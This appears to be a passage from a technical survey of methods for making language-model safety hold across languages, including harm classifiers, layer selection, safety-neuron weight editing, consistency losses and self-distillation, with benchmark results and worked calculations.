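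That fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it seems to use only six models, and a curve with three adjustable constants can follow almost any series that rises and levels off. Models in one family also have similar designs and training data and differ mainly in size. The larger ones are better at Swahili, at recognising harm and at most other things, so the fit can't show that improving a model's Swahili alone would improve its recognition of harm. Curves for Thai and for the newer Qwen3 models had an average R² of about 0.90, but they also use only Qwen models.

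Comparing many languages within one model avoids the problem of model size. *OMNIGUARD* did this with Llama 3.3 70B in 72 languages and ciphers. Where the model judged the sentiment of text more accurately, a classifier also tended to detect harm more accurately from the model's internal states. The link was loose, since harm detection was fairly accurate in some languages where the sentiment judgments were close to guessing. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and reached a compatible conclusion, finding that several trace poor transfer mainly to too little pretraining text in the language.

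### Choosing layers for images and speech

*OMNIGUARD* chooses its layer by a simpler measure, the U-Score:

U-Score = average cosine similarity of translations − average cosine similarity of unrelated sentences in the two languages

Unlike LASA's rule, the U-Score doesn't penalise a layer for grouping sentences by language. If translations have a similarity of 0.45 and unrelated sentences in two languages have a similarity of 0.20, its value is 0.25, even if two unrelated English sentences have a similarity of 0.70.

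In Llama 3.3 70B, the U-Score peaked at layer 57 of 81. The researchers trained a small classifier there on 2,800 English examples and their translations into half of a set of 73 natural languages and ciphers. It was 86.22% accurate across the 53 natural languages in the set. It averaged 81.9% on the languages and ciphers left out of training, so its recognition of harm transferred. Accuracy also depended on the layer. On four sets of toxic and harmless texts, it averaged 73.4% at layer 57, compared with 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer.

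The gap between 73.4% and 86.22% is notable because many of the other test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100% on them.

Accuracy averaged 88.31% for images and 93.09% for speech, but these figures don't measure transfer from text. For each modality, the researchers used a different model and trained a new classifier, one on about 3,000 harmful and 517 harmless image requests and the other on synthetic speech. They used similarity to text only to choose the layer (22 of 28 for images and 21 of 32 for speech). To test transfer, they would have had to train a classifier on text and apply it unchanged to images or speech.

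*OMNIGUARD* also detects harm without changing how the model responds. A developer can send a stock refusal whenever the classifier flags a request, even if the model would have answered it. If the classifier misses a request, the model responds as it would have without the classifier. LASA lets the model word its own refusal and suggest a safe alternative, but this works only if the model acts on the note.

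A separate classifier is easy to update. One trained only on English was right about half the time on requests disguised as computer code, which is no better than guessing, but fewer than five examples raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

### Mapping other languages onto English

Where languages are too weakly similar, developers can try to increase the similarity. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, do this with one calculation instead of further training. They first identify "safety neurons", units whose activity differs strongly between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the English safety neurons also reduced harmful answers in other languages, but unevenly. Languages with little training text shared fewer of these neurons with English.

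The edit aims to make a harmful request in another language activate these neurons as its English version does. Let X be the neurons' inputs for harmful requests in other languages, D the gap between the English activity and the current activity, and X_safe the inputs for harmless requests. The change in weights, ΔW, minimises

‖X ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The first term closes the gap, the second limits the effect on harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. For one neuron with one input, and one request of each kind, the solution is

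ΔW = x × D / (x² + γ × x_safe² + λ)

Suppose x = 2, D = 3, γ = 1 and λ is close to zero. If the harmless request has an input of 0, ΔW is 1.5, which closes the whole gap without changing the neuron's activity on the harmless request. If the harmless request also has an input of 2, ΔW is 0.75. The neuron's activity then rises by 1.5 for both requests, which is half the intended increase for the harmful request and an unwanted change for the harmless one. The edit can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests only if the model already distinguishes them in the other language.

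The results were mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers to 313 prompts fell from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 48 to 24 in Hebrew. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, they fell from 179 to 144 in Bengali but rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew. The edit worked better as a supplement to multilingual preference training, which alone left Qwen with 25 harmful answers in Bengali. Adding the edit reduced this to 11. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge mostly changed little, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

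### Training for consistent representations or answers

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, add a consistency loss to ordinary safety training in English. For each prompt, they take the last token's state in every language, pass it through a learned linear projection, scale the result to length 1 and put the vectors side by side in a matrix. If all the vectors lie along one line, the matrix has only one non-zero singular value, and the loss grows as the others grow. For two languages whose vectors have a cosine similarity of s, the singular values are

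√(1 + s) and √(1 − s)

At s = 0.6 they are 1.26 and 0.63, and at s = 1 they are 1.41 and 0.

At s = −1 there is also only one non-zero value, so vectors pointing in opposite directions satisfy the loss equally well. So does a projection that sends every prompt to the same vector. The loss doesn't keep harmful and harmless requests apart, so the English safety training has to do that.

The method worked well. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 6% of Swahili prompts before training, 7% after safety training in English alone and 93% after training with the added loss. These prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, which included Swahili translations. On MultiJail, in five languages left out of training (Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese), harmful compliance was 3.6% without the loss and 0.5% with it, but Qwen was already fairly safe in those languages. Leaving Swahili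 out of training, as LASA did, would have been a harder test.

Bu and colleagues found that safety improved most when they applied the consistency loss near the output. LASA and this loss use their layers differently, which may explain why the result seems to contradict LASA. LASA reads a judgment about meaning, which is easiest where language matters least, while the loss is meant to control the answer. At the last layer, the state of the last prompt token alone determines the first token of the reply, so similar states there should produce similar openings. That state also has to specify the language of the reply, which may be why applying the loss at the last layer hurt general ability in other languages more than applying it at middle-to-late layers.

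Training a model to match answers across languages doesn't require choosing a layer. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a harmful request in Bengali, for example, along with its English version and instructions to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student sees only the Bengali request and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. Training used English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. In Swahili, which was not used in training, Llama 3 8B's failure rate on MultiJail fell from 69.5% to 4.1%.

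After one version of this training, Qwen3-8B still had a 63.8% failure rate in Swahili, but invalid replies made up 57.1 points of that and harmful replies only 6.7. The model struggled more with writing Swahili than with refusing. Benchmarks that combine the two kinds of failure can make a model look far more dangerous in a language than it is.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) takes a more targeted approach. It traces the pathways through the network that refusal depends on in well-resourced languages, and trains the model to process harmful requests in other languages through those same pathways. Before this training, the model was safer in languages that shared more of these pathways, and it lost more safety in those languages when the researchers blocked the shared parts.

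All these methods need some text with the same meaning in several languages, but they differ in how much they need and what they assume.

| Method | Paired data | Assumption about shared meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Translated requests to choose the layer, and labelled requests and replies in three languages | The model already represents the target language by meaning at that layer |
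| Liang and colleagues | Translated harmful requests, plus harmless ones | A small linear edit can move harmful states towards English without moving harmless ones |
| Bu and colleagues | Translated prompts, with replies in English only | All versions of a prompt should lie along one direction |
| Qin and colleagues | Translated harmful requests, with no replies | The model refuses reliably when it has the English version |
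| *Who Bridges Safety?* | Translated harmful requests and correct answers | Languages share part of the route to refusal |

Translation can break these assumptions. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) trains a model to answer a prompt as it would if someone translated the prompt, let the model answer in the other language and translated the answer back. Its guarantee for more than two languages requires the translators to agree, so that translating from Yoruba to English through French gives the same result as translating directly. Even one translation may change the meaning of a question about killing a Python process. Training for consistency also teaches a model to give the same advice across languages even where local law or custom calls for different advice.
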